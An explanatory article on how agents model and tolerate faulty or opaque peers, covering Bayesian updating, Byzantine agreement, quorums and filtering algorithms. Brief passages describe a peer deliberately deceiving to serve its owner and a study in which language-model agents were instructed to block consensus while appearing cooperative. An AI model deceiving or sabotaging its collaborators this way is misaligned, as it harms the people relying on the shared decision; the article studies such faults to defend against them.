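# Modelling peer agents whose reasoning is opaque or inconsistent

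## Opaque, inconsistent and unpredictable peers

In computer science and game theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a control program, a robot, a trading firm or a language model with access to tools. An agent's peers are the other agents it works alongside but does not control. A peer may pass on a sensor reading, vote on a shared decision or hand over code. The agent that receives this input must decide what to do with it, usually before anyone knows whether it is right. This becomes hard when the agent cannot see how the peer reached its answer, or when the peer's answers are no longer consistent with one another.

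To forecast a peer, an agent needs a model of it. Albrecht and Stone's (2018) survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, defines a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the peer, such as its next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. A model can be as crude as "right nine times in ten" or "an enemy who wants the plan to fail". Researchers call a hypothesis about how a peer chooses its actions, given what it has seen, a *type*, and an agent can hold several types at once with a probability on each.

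Peers with hidden reasoning are now common in commercial software. Agent2Agent, a standard Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different vendors hand tasks to one another. Its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, but how it does the work stays private. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this privacy as a benefit because agents can collaborate without exposing their internal memory or proprietary logic. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that the standard was in production use within its first year.

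### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

A peer is opaque when the agent can observe its messages and actions but not its internal reasoning. It is inconsistent when its statements conflict with each other, with its actions or with its earlier pattern of behaviour. It is unpredictable when the agent's model of it predicts its behaviour poorly.

A peer is opaque when other agents can't see how it reasons, but that doesn't imply that it reasons well or badly. Few people who use a pocket calculator could explain how it finds a square root, yet they are right to rely on it. Unpredictability depends on the forecaster as well as the peer. Suppose a peer answers correctly on odd days of the month and wrongly on even days. Its answers are highly inconsistent, but an agent that has noticed the pattern can predict almost perfectly whether they will be correct, while an agent that tracks only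 the peer's average success rate does no better than chance.

A consistent agent is not necessarily right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency by giving 15 language models the same tasks five times. One test set had 165 research tasks involving the web and files, and the other had 26 simulated customer-service cases. If a model succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. No successes also give 1, so a model that fails every time is correctly scored as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals that its user does not share.

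Outcome consistency was low across all the models, including recent ones, even though the experimenters set the temperature (the control for deliberate randomness in word choice) to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The remaining sources of variation included rounding in floating-point arithmetic and server load. The models tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two test sets, with one software set-up for each, so the exact levels of consistency may not carry over to other work. Still, if a language-model peer answers the same question differently on different days, the agent should be slow to look for a deep reason.

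(One trap in the vocabulary: what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability is a match between a model's stated confidence and its results. An agent with a good outside model can forecast a peer whose own statements of confidence are worthless.)

### What can lie behind one odd report

Suppose a peer in a warehouse has reported shelf 7 full every morning for a month. This morning it reports the shelf empty, while the agent's own stock list still has it full. Quite different things could have happened:

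- A random error. The peer misread the shelf once and will read it correctly tomorrow.
- A lasting malfunction. Someone knocked its camera askew, and every report from now on is suspect.
- New information. A lorry came in the night, the shelf really is empty, and the stock list is out of date.
- A different goal. The peer works for the sales department, which wants to know what is left to sell. Customers have reserved everything on shelf 7, so for that purpose the shelf is empty.
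- Learning. The peer is trying out a new way of reading shelves, and this report is one of its trials.
- Deception. The peer knows that the shelf is full and wants the agent to order more stock from the peer's owner.

Several of these involve no defect in the peer. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) collect the ways in which sensible behaviour can look irrational. The observer may not know the peer's goal, or the two may have different models of the game they are in. A learning agent often takes random actions on purpose to find out whether something better exists. They also distinguish irrational behaviour, which really happened and needs explaining, from unreliable observation, where noise in the data shows an odd act that never took place. In the warehouse, the peer may have sent "full" and the network may have garbled it.

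The right reaction depends on the cause. If the report was a random error, the agent should ignore it but keep using the peer. If the peer is malfunctioning, the agent should ignore its later reports too. If the lorry did come, this is the most useful report the peer has sent all month, but an agent that discards any report that breaks the usual pattern would ignore it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

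Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for weighing two explanations against each other when a piece of evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 that a peer is broken mean one chance that it is broken for every nine that it is sound, which is a probability of 10%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation holds, divided by its probability if the second does.

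Suppose one in ten peers of a certain make is broken. A broken peer sends a wrong report half the time, and a working one does so one time in ten. If an agent knows nothing else about its peer and receives a wrong report from it, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The odds that the peer is broken rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%. The same result follows from counting 100 such peers. Of these, 5 of the 10 broken ones and 9 of the 90 working ones send a wrong report, so 5 of the 14 wrong reports come from broken peers.

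So even after a wrong report, the peer is more likely sound than broken. A second wrong report multiplies the odds by 5 again, to 25 to 9, or about a 74% chance that the peer is broken. The second update assumes that errors are independent given the peer's condition. If a sound peer's mistakes come in clusters, the second error is weaker evidence than the first. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one in a hundred peers of this make were broken, a single wrong report would raise the probability to only about 5%. Two agents with different starting probabilities can therefore see the same report, agree on the likelihood ratio, calculate correctly and still disagree about the peer.

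The rule also explains why one odd observation rarely reveals its cause. Suppose an agent receives a wrong report and considers two causes, a broken camera and deceit, each of which would produce a wrong report half the time. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the report doesn't change their odds, however surprising it is. To distinguish them, the agent needs an observation that is more likely under one cause than the other. A broken camera will probably get shelf 8 wrong as well, whereas a deceiver has reason to lie only where lying benefits it. Deception is the hardest cause to isolate this way, because a competent deceiver will try to keep the ratio near 1 by behaving as an honest peer would.

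Exceptions arise when an explanation rules out the observation altogether. Albrecht and Stone distinguish models in which a peer always takes the same action after the same history from models that allow the action to vary. A single departure refutes a model of the first kind, because the model gave that departure zero probability. An agent that knows its peer is a simple deterministic program can therefore learn a lot from one anomaly, but it is seldom safe to assume this of a language model or a person.

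### The ladder of faults

Researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by sending messages, mostly leave motives aside and classify faults by what a faulty machine may do. They start from the correct agent, which follows the agreed protocol and computes what it is supposed to, and rank departures from this behaviour by severity.

| Fault | What the peer does | In the warehouse |
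|---|---|---|
| Crash | Works properly, then stops for good | No more reports after Tuesday |
| Omission | Fails to send or receive some messages | Wednesday's report never comes, Thursday's does |
| Timing | Responds outside the permitted time | The morning report comes in the evening |
| Byzantine | Anything at all | "Full" to one agent, "empty" to another |

Each class of fault in the table includes the classes above it. In *Lecture Given by Lindsey Kuper on April 20th, 2020 via YouTube*, Kuper (2020) explains that a crash is the omission of every message from some moment on, and that an omission is a response that comes infinitely late. A method that handles Byzantine faults therefore also handles all milder faults. Even mild faults can be hard to identify. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, an agent that hears nothing cannot tell a crashed peer from a slow one.

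The last entry in the table is a case of equivocation, which means telling different recipients different things in the same round. It is the most troublesome thing a Byzantine peer can do, and it can happen by accident. For example, a failing circuit may output a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1.

In the 1999 survey *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, Gärtner says that engineers must specify which faults a system should tolerate before they can build the protection. Recent work on language-model agents, such as *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), starts from the Byzantine fault model. That is the cautious choice, though a language-model peer often fails in a more limited way. It sends its message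 on time, in the right format and with the same content to everyone, but the content is mistaken. This is called an epistemic fault, a wrong judgement by an agent that otherwise follows the protocol. The closest classical category is the response failure in St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance*, where a server sends a wrong value.

Faults also differ in how long they last. St. Olaf College distinguishes transient faults, which occur once, from intermittent ones, which come and go, and permanent ones, which last until someone repairs the component. A single error could be any of the three, so engineers count errors over time. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (2025) describes a component that selects among redundant inputs to a controller. It counts consecutive faulty cycles for each input, resets the count to zero when the fault clears, and permanently excludes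 the input if the count reaches a set limit. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) explains the alpha-count, in which past errors affect the total for longer. Each error adds 1, and each correct cycle multiplies the total by a factor K below 1.

The two rules can give different results on the same evidence. If a component alternates between wrong and right, starting with wrong, a consecutive count goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never reaches its limit of 2, so it never flags the component. An alpha-count with K = 0.9 goes 1, 0.9, 1.9, 1.71, 2.71, 2.44, 3.44, and with a threshold of 3 it flags the component at the seventh cycle. The drawback of the longer memory is that a sound component's occasional errors also linger in the total.

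### Five responses

An agent that doubts a peer can tolerate it, filter its messages, discount them, infer what drives it or check its work. Tolerating a peer means designing the group's decision procedure to reach the right result whatever the faulty members do, provided there are no more than f of them, where f is the maximum the method is designed to withstand. The agent doesn't have to judge which members are faulty, but the group must be large enough. For example, three generals who exchange unsigned messages cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor. Filtering limits how far any one message can move the result, for example by dropping the highest and lowest readings before taking an average.

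The remaining responses require a view about the particular peer or piece of work. Discounting means giving a peer's report less weight the more the agent doubts the peer, whether because of its record or its contradictions. Inference means trying to work out the goal, belief or condition behind the peer's behaviour, and is the only one of the five responses that could reveal that "empty" meant "sold". Checking means testing the report itself, without relying on the peer. It takes time or money, and is worthwhile only if the result might change what the agent does.

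An agent that ignores every doubtful peer may avoid wrong decisions but never reach any decision at all. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing wrong is ever decided, from liveness, which means that something is eventually decided. In Gärtner's example of a road junction, safety requires that two lights never show green at once, and liveness requires that every waiting car eventually gets to cross. If all the lights are stuck on red, the junction meets the safety condition but fails the liveness condition, because no car can cross.

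### The record of peer B

Peer B sends an agent a series of reports. The agent cannot see how B arrives at them, but it later checks whether each one was right.

| Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 18 right; reports 5 and 12 wrong |
| 21 | wrong |
| 22 | wrong |
| 23 | right |
| 24 | wrong |
| 25 | wrong |

Report 26 has just arrived, and the agent has not yet checked it. Should it act on the report?

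B may have broken down after report 20, or it may be as good as ever and have had a bad run. It may also have moved on to harder questions, or built up a good record before it began to deceive. The table leaves out how much a wrong decision would harm the agent and the resources it would need to check report 26 first, and the answer depends on both.

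## Byzantine agreement when no one knows who is faulty

In the late 1970s, engineers at SRI International were developing an aircraft-control computer called SIFT. Several processors would do the same work so that the computer could carry on if one failed. The designers expected simple majority voting to settle any disagreement between processors. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) call that expectation naive and show why it fails.

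Suppose processors P, Q and R vote on whether to open a valve. P votes yes and Q votes no. R is faulty and sends yes to P but no to Q. P counts two votes to one for opening the valve and Q counts two to one against, so they reach opposite decisions even though both have counted correctly.

The solution is to use a method that tolerates up to f faulty agents, whether or not they conspire. Nobody has to find out what is wrong with R, or even that R is faulty.

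### Agreement and validity

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story. Several generals surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. They must settle on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors. (Lamport had noticed how much attention another problem in computer science owed to a story about dining philosophers. His generals were Albanian until a colleague reminded him that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

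In the basic version one general, the commander, sends an order to all the others, the lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

- Agreement: all correct lieutenants obey the same order.
- Validity: if the commander is correct, every correct lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Agreement and validity are each easy to satisfy alone but difficult to satisfy together. Lieutenants who always retreat will always agree, but they violate validity when a correct commander orders an attack. If they instead obey whatever order they receive, they satisfy validity, but a faulty commander can break agreement by sending them different orders.

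Such a method also solves the valve problem. Each agent takes a turn as commander and sends its own vote or sensor reading to the rest. At the end, all the correct agents hold the same list of values, so any fixed rule, such as taking the majority, gives them the same answer. Pease and colleagues state the two conditions in terms of this list. The correct agents must all compute the same list, and each correct agent's entry must be its true value. A faulty agent's entry can be anything, as long as it is the same on every correct agent's list.

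### Three agents cannot tolerate one faulty agent

In the first case, messages are unsigned, or "oral" in the story's terms. Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message has not come. But a faulty agent can misreport what another agent told it.

Take a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three being faulty. The commander gives its orders, and each lieutenant then tells the other what it heard. Three cases are enough for the proof:

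| Faulty agent | Order to Lieutenant 1 | Order to Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 1 tells Lieutenant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | "I heard retreat" | "I heard attack" |
| Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat | "I heard retreat" | "I heard attack" |
| Commander | attack | retreat | "I heard retreat" | "I heard attack" |

When Lieutenant 2 is faulty, the commander is correct and has ordered an attack, so validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. When Lieutenant 1 is faulty, the commander is correct and has ordered a retreat, so validity requires Lieutenant 2 to retreat.

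Now suppose the commander is faulty. Lieutenant 1 receives exactly the messages it would receive if Lieutenant 2 were faulty, so it attacks. Lieutenant 2 receives exactly the messages it would receive if Lieutenant 1 were faulty, so it retreats. Neither lieutenant is faulty, yet they act differently. Any rule that satisfies validity when a lieutenant is faulty therefore breaks agreement when the commander is faulty.

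Pease and colleagues prove that the task stays impossible even with an unlimited number of rounds, because a faulty agent can keep sending whatever a correct agent would have sent in one of the other cases. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that proof and warn them not to rely on the short version, because they had seen equally plausible arguments for false results.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose six agents had a method that tolerated two faulty ones. Three agents could then use it, with each playing two of the six parts. If one of the three were faulty, at most two parts would go wrong, which the method tolerates. The three agents would then tolerate one faulty agent, which the table shows is impossible, so no such method exists. The same reasoning rules out tolerating f faulty agents in any group of 3f or fewer (apart from the trivial case of two agents), and the smallest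 group that can tolerate them has 3f + 1.

Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of generals needed to tolerate a traitor. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do this despite a traitor, the commander could send "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant who arrived at a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who arrived at 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Because their times differ by at most ten minutes, one lieutenant could never choose to attack while the other chose to retreat. The three generals would then have reached exact agreement, which is impossible when one of them is a traitor.

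### Four agents can

With a fourth agent the task becomes possible, and the method for one faulty agent is short:

1. The commander sends its order to all three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one direct and two relayed, and obeys the majority. If a report is missing it counts as "retreat", and if there is no majority the lieutenant retreats.

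The table shows two runs of this method. In the first, the commander orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is faulty and tells the others that it heard "retreat". In the second, the commander is faulty and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 but "retreat" to Lieutenants 2 and 3.

| Faulty agent | Correct lieutenant | Direct order | Relayed orders | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
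| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | retreat |

A faulty lieutenant can spoil only one of the three reports that each correct lieutenant holds, so the true order keeps its majority. A faulty commander can send any orders it likes, but all three lieutenants are then correct, because only one agent is faulty. They relay faithfully, end up with the same three reports and reach the same result. Lieutenant 1 rightly disregards the order it received directly.

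No one has identified which participant is faulty. When Lieutenant 3 is faulty, Lieutenant 1 receives two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat". Lieutenant 1 would receive the same reports if Lieutenant 3 were honest and the commander had told Lieutenant 3 to retreat. The method works because Lieutenant 1 should attack in both cases.

For larger f, each lieutenant relays the order it received by acting as commander in a smaller version of the same method. Over f + 1 rounds, the agents also pass on reports of what others said they heard.

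### Signatures make equivocation provable

The three-agent proof depends on a lieutenant being able to misquote the commander, which digital signatures prevent. A digital signature is data, attached to a message, that only the signer can produce but anyone can check. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a correct agent's signature or alter a signed message without detection.

In the three-agent example, if Lieutenant 2 is faulty and the commander has ordered only an attack, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce an order to retreat that bears the commander's signature. It can stay silent, but Lieutenant 1 still has the signed order to attack and obeys it. If the commander is faulty and sends one lieutenant a signed order to attack and the other a signed order to retreat, each lieutenant forwards the order it received. Both lieutenants then hold both signed orders, so they apply a rule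 fixed beforehand, such as retreating when orders conflict, and take the same action.

Only the commander could have made both signatures, so the lieutenants have also learnt that the commander is faulty, which four agents with unsigned messages could not learn. Either lieutenant can prove the commander's fault to a third party who was not there.

The method works for any number of agents and any number f of faulty ones, provided it runs for f + 1 rounds. The extra rounds guard against a faulty commander secretly giving a second order to a faulty lieutenant, who holds it back and shows it to just one correct agent at the last moment. Each agent that passes on an order adds its signature, and an order that arrives in the final round must carry f + 1 different signatures. At least one of the signers is therefore correct, and it sent the order to everyone else when it signed.

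In a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport says that 2f + 1 agents are enough with signatures. With that many, the correct agents also outnumber the f faulty ones in any later majority vote.

A signature proves who sent a statement, but not that the statement is true. A peer that signs the same false report for everyone has not equivocated, so its messages contain no contradiction that others could show. Someone could also replay an old signed order as if it were new, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages.

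### Why two quorums cannot contradict each other

Practical systems usually have to make a long series of decisions, and they do it by voting. A quorum is the number of matching votes required before a decision counts. In a group of 3f + 1 agents, the usual quorum is 2f + 1.

An agent cannot safely wait for more votes than that. The f faulty agents may never vote, and only 2f + 1 others remain. Fortunately, 2f + 1 votes are also enough to rule out two conflicting decisions. Two quorums contain 2(2f + 1) = 4f + 2 votes between them, but the group has only 3f + 1 members, so the number of agents in both quorums is at least

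(4f + 2) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

At most f of the agents in both quorums are faulty, so at least one is correct. A correct agent votes only once on each question, so there cannot be one quorum for "yes" and another for "no".

For f = 1 there are four agents and a quorum is three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of them is correct. With only three agents, each can count on receiving only two votes. Two pairs may share just one member, and if that member equivocates, one pair can decide "yes" and the other "no", as in the vote about the valve.

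Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* turned the theory into a system fast enough for real online services. Dunham's *PBFT* summarises the design: one agent acts as primary, and a quorum system keeps the copies of the service consistent. The agents authenticate most messages with codes based on shared secret keys, because the codes take less computing than digital signatures.

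### When messages can take any length of time

The methods in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" assume that an agent can tell when a message is not coming. In practice, the agent sets a time limit, which is reliable only if message delay has a known maximum and the agents' clocks roughly agree. Neither condition is certain to hold on the internet.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982) that in an asynchronous system, where messages may take any length of time, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the correct agents will ever decide if even one agent may fail. The proof holds even when no agent lies and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. It only requires that one agent may stop at a critical moment, because the others can't distinguish it from a slow agent whose vote might still change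 the outcome.

This means only that some unlucky sequence of delays can always keep real systems from finishing, not that they usually hang. Designers must therefore choose what to give up when the network is unreliable. Castro and Liskov kept safety, so their system never makes two conflicting decisions, however late messages arrive. Liveness holds only while messages arrive reasonably promptly, as Dunham notes. When they don't, the system may stop making decisions until the network recovers.

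### A Byzantine fault in the space shuttle

At 12:12 GMT on 13 May 2008, a cracked diode caused accidental equivocation in a space shuttle that was loading fuel for mission STS-124. The shuttle's four main computers were supposed to agree, but Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* describes how one disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer diverged, leaving only two that matched. During troubleshooting those two also diverged, and no two of the four agreed.

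All four computers were working. The fault was in a separate unit that sent them data over a shared line. A diode in that unit had cracked all the way through, which made it behave like a capacitor. This weakened some of the electrical pulses so much that whether a computer could read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, Computer 4 probably had the least sensitive receiver and so missed them first. As the crack widened, the pulses shrank further and the other computers began to miss them too.

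The data unit corresponded to the faulty commander, and the computers to the lieutenants. According to NASA, four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, but the designers had not written the fault-handling software correctly for this kind of failure.

Disagreement with the majority was a poor sign of which part had failed. Driscoll warns against mechanisms that remove whichever machine is outvoted, because a Byzantine fault can make them remove one healthy machine after another. NASA reports a similar danger from tests of a data network for cars. Experimenters bombarded a controller chip with heavy ions, and the damaged chip began to send its messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted a message that came early and chips with slow clocks rejected it, so the network split into two groups. The network's rules then required the smaller group to shut down, even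 if the damaged chip was in the larger one.

Signatures are less useful against such faults than the theory suggests. *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004), a paper on these faults in several real systems, concludes that cryptography is not a useful solution in practice. If a signal is so weak that receivers read it differently, a signature may be valid at one receiver and invalid at another.

### The price of not asking who is faulty

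An agent that uses these methods needs no theory about its peers, but it pays for that in other ways. The most obvious cost is extra agents and messages. The figures below are for the unsigned method and a single order, with every relayed report counted as a separate message:

| Faulty agents tolerated (f) | Agents required | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
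| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

Agents can combine many of these reports into one message, and later designs need far less communication. The numbers of agents and rounds are harder to reduce. Lamport and colleagues cite a proof that no method tolerating f traitors can always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

The designers also have to choose f before they know how many agents will fail. Suppose four agents use a quorum of three, which is right for f = 1, and two of them turn out to be faulty. If the two stop, the remaining two can never collect three votes, so the group loses liveness but makes no wrong decision. If the two equivocate, they can vote "yes" with one correct agent and "no" with the other. Both sides then have a quorum, and the group loses safety without any warning. Castro and Liskov soften the limit by restoring the agents to a clean state at intervals. Dunham explains that the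 system can then survive more than f failures over its lifetime, as long as no more than f occur within each interval.

Reliability also depends on the agents outside the faulty set computing properly. Lamport and colleagues say that voting makes a system reliable only if all the correct processors produce the same output from the same input. Identical copies of a program do that, but they also share its bugs, and one bug can put every copy in the faulty set at once. To avoid this, separate teams can write different versions to the same specification. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on Castro and Liskov's work, points out that this is difficult and does not always work, since programmers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. Language models may not even produce the same output from the same input, since Rabanser and colleagues found that repeated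 runs of identical tasks often ended differently. If enough peers share an epistemic fault, their votes form a valid quorum for a wrong answer.

Suppose that peer B, which made four errors in its last five reports, is one of four agents that inspect the same machine part and vote on whether it is sound. If the other three are correct and agree, their votes make a quorum, and B's vote can't change the result. Nobody has to decide whether B has broken down or become deceitful, and the calculation doesn't use B's record.

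But if only B can see the part, B is in the commander's position. The protocol can ensure that every correct agent receives the same version of report 26, but not that the report is right. An agent that works with B alone gets an even weaker guarantee, since it has no other peers to compare reports with.

### Language models asked to agree

All of this assumes that a correct agent runs the algorithm exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested language models that were told in a prompt to reach agreement and had to work out how to do so themselves.

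Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposed a number, gave a reason that all the others could read, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid consensus if all the honest agents ended with the same number and that number was one of their starting values. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. The faulty agents, also language models, had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could propose whatever they liked, but they could not send different messages to different agents, forge messages or block them.

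The experimenters had thus removed the faulty agents, which make the classical problem hard. Without them, an ordinary program would solve the game almost at once by having every agent announce a starting number and then adopt the lowest.

Berdoz and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models from the same family, running each configuration 25 times. Without any faulty agents, only 41.6% of runs reached valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

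Warning agents that some of them might be faulty also made agreement less likely, although none were faulty. The 14B model reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs when the prompt included the warning, compared with 75.4% when it didn't, and runs without the warning took about half as long.

The two prompts differed in more than the warning. Agents who got no warning were told that everyone was honest and urged to trust each other. When voting, they had to judge whether all the proposals matched, while the warned agents had to judge whether the *honest* ones did, without knowing which those were. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore come from the reassurance or the harder question.

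The gap is also uncertain in size. Three group sizes with 25 runs each give 75 runs per prompt, for which a rough 95% interval on the difference stretches from about 2 to 31 percentage points. (The paper reports 600 fault-free runs in total, twice what its twelve configurations of 25 would give. With 150 runs per prompt the interval would be about 6 to 27 points.)

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones, all using the 14B model. Even one faulty agent made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time (in classical terms, a liveness failure) and rarely settled on an invalid result (a safety failure).

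The voting rule explains only some of the stalling. With four faulty agents among twelve, stopping takes eight votes, so one hesitant honest agent can hold up the group if the faulty ones refuse to stop. With one faulty agent among nine, stopping takes six votes, which the eight honest agents could have supplied on their own. The prompt may have contributed here. One line said that *all* agents had to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter line would wait for the faulty agent to propose the same number too.

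The study tested only two small models from one family. Its results show that asking agents to agree does not reliably produce agreement, even when they have no stake in the answer, but they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. The 14B model did much better than the 8B model, which is a reason to expect better results from larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The study also did not mix models from different developers or try more than one strategy for the faulty agents.

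These agents were not running the classical algorithms, so the results are not evidence against those algorithms. A developer who needs a group of language models to reach a common decision can let the models propose values and use ordinary code to relay the values and count the votes.

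## Filtering messages to limit what any one peer can do

Many shared decisions need only approximate agreement. For example, two clocks that differ by a microsecond are usually close enough. In such cases, an agent can discard the most extreme values it receives and average the rest, without deciding whether any peer is faulty.

### Approximate agreement

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, relaxed the generals' problem in this way. Their agents start with any real numbers and must meet two conditions:

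- Agreement: all correct agents end with values within ε of each other, where ε is a small distance chosen in advance.
- Validity: every correct agent's final value lies within the range of the correct agents' starting values.

In each round, every agent sends its value to all the others. It then takes the values it has received together with its own, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and averages what is left. (In larger groups it averages only the lowest remaining value and every f-th value after that.)

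Suppose there are four agents and f = 1. The correct agents hold 20, 22 and 24, and the faulty one sends each of them a different number:

| Own value | Faulty agent sends | Values left after discarding | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 22, 24 | 23 |
| 22 | 22 | 22, 22 | 22 |
| 24 | 0 | 20, 22 | 21 |

The correct agents were up to 4 apart and are now at most 2 apart, despite the equivocation. Dolev and colleagues prove that every round at least halves the spread, so six rounds bring these agents within 0.1 of one another.

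Faulty values cannot move the average outside the range of the correct agents' values. If a value higher than every correct one remained after filtering, the f values discarded above it would also be higher than every correct one. That would make f + 1 faulty values, but there are at most f.

Approximate agreement requires 3f + 1 agents, as many as exact agreement, but it remains possible when messages can take any length of time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement under that condition. With at least 5f + 1 agents, the method of Dolev and colleagues still brings the correct agents' values as close together as the designer likes.

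### Filtering with only local information

In a large network of sensors or robots, an agent may hear only from a few neighbours. Under the simplest rule, each agent keeps replacing its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. This is easy to sabotage, because a single agent that never changes its value can eventually pull all the others' values to its own.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a filtered version of this rule. It belongs to a family of algorithms that discard extreme values and average some of the rest, called mean-subsequence-reduced or MSR algorithms. The weighted version, W-MSR, assumes that each correct agent has at most F faulty neighbours. In every round the agent does the following:

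1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

Suppose F = 1 and an agent with value 21 has neighbours with values 20, 22, 23 and 90. Three values lie above 21, and the agent discards the highest, 90. Only 20 lies below, so the agent discards that as well. With equal weights, its new value is (21 + 22 + 23) / 3 = 22. A plain average of all five values would be 35.2.

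The neighbour that sent 90 would have gained little by sending a less conspicuous value. Any value of 23 or more gives a result of 22, any value of 20 or less gives 21, and anything between them gives a result between 21 and 22. One faulty neighbour can therefore change this agent's result by at most 1 in a round.

An agent that uses W-MSR never discards its own value. In the older MSR algorithms, an agent with an unusual value may discard it along with the other extremes, losing information it knows to be correct.

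### Why the layout of the network matters

W-MSR keeps every correct agent within the range of the correct agents' values on any network, but whether the agents ever agree depends on who hears from whom. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with F = 2 and eight agents in two groups of four. Every agent hears from the three others in its own group and two in the other. The first group starts at one value and the second at another.

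Each agent sees two values that differ from its own, both from the other group, and discards them. It averages the rest, which all equal its own value, so its value never changes. The groups disagree forever although no agent is faulty. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since cutting it in two requires removing at least five agents.

The outcome depends on whether enough information from outside a group reaches any single member directly. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network *r-robust* if, for every two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside that group. The network of eight agents isn't 3-robust, because no agent in either group has more than two neighbours outside its own group.

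With F = 2, an agent that has three outside neighbours will keep at least one outside value, so 3-robustness would have ended the stalemate. But 3-robustness is not always enough when some agents are faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues show a 3-robust network with two groups in which only one member of each group has three outside neighbours. If those two members are faulty and never change their values, the groups again fail to agree.

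*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that (2F + 1)-robustness is a sufficient condition. Of an agent's 2F + 1 outside neighbours, at most F are faulty. If the other F + 1 all hold values on the same side of the agent's own value, the filter discards at most F of them, so at least one correct outside value remains. A network in which every agent hears from every other is r-robust, where r is half the number of agents, rounded up. Five such agents form a 3-robust network, which is enough for F = 1.

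An agent can run the filter without knowing the layout of the network, but the designer has to know it and provide the extra links that a larger F requires.

### A correct agent with unusual information

Suppose the values 20, 21, 22, 23 and 90 come from five warehouse thermometers that all exchange values, and the one reading 90 is correct because it is next to a fire. With F = 1, the other four discard its value in every round and settle near 22. The thermometer by the fire averages its own value with its neighbours', so its value falls to 39 after one round, about 26 after two and about 23 after three. By then, none of the five values indicates a fire.

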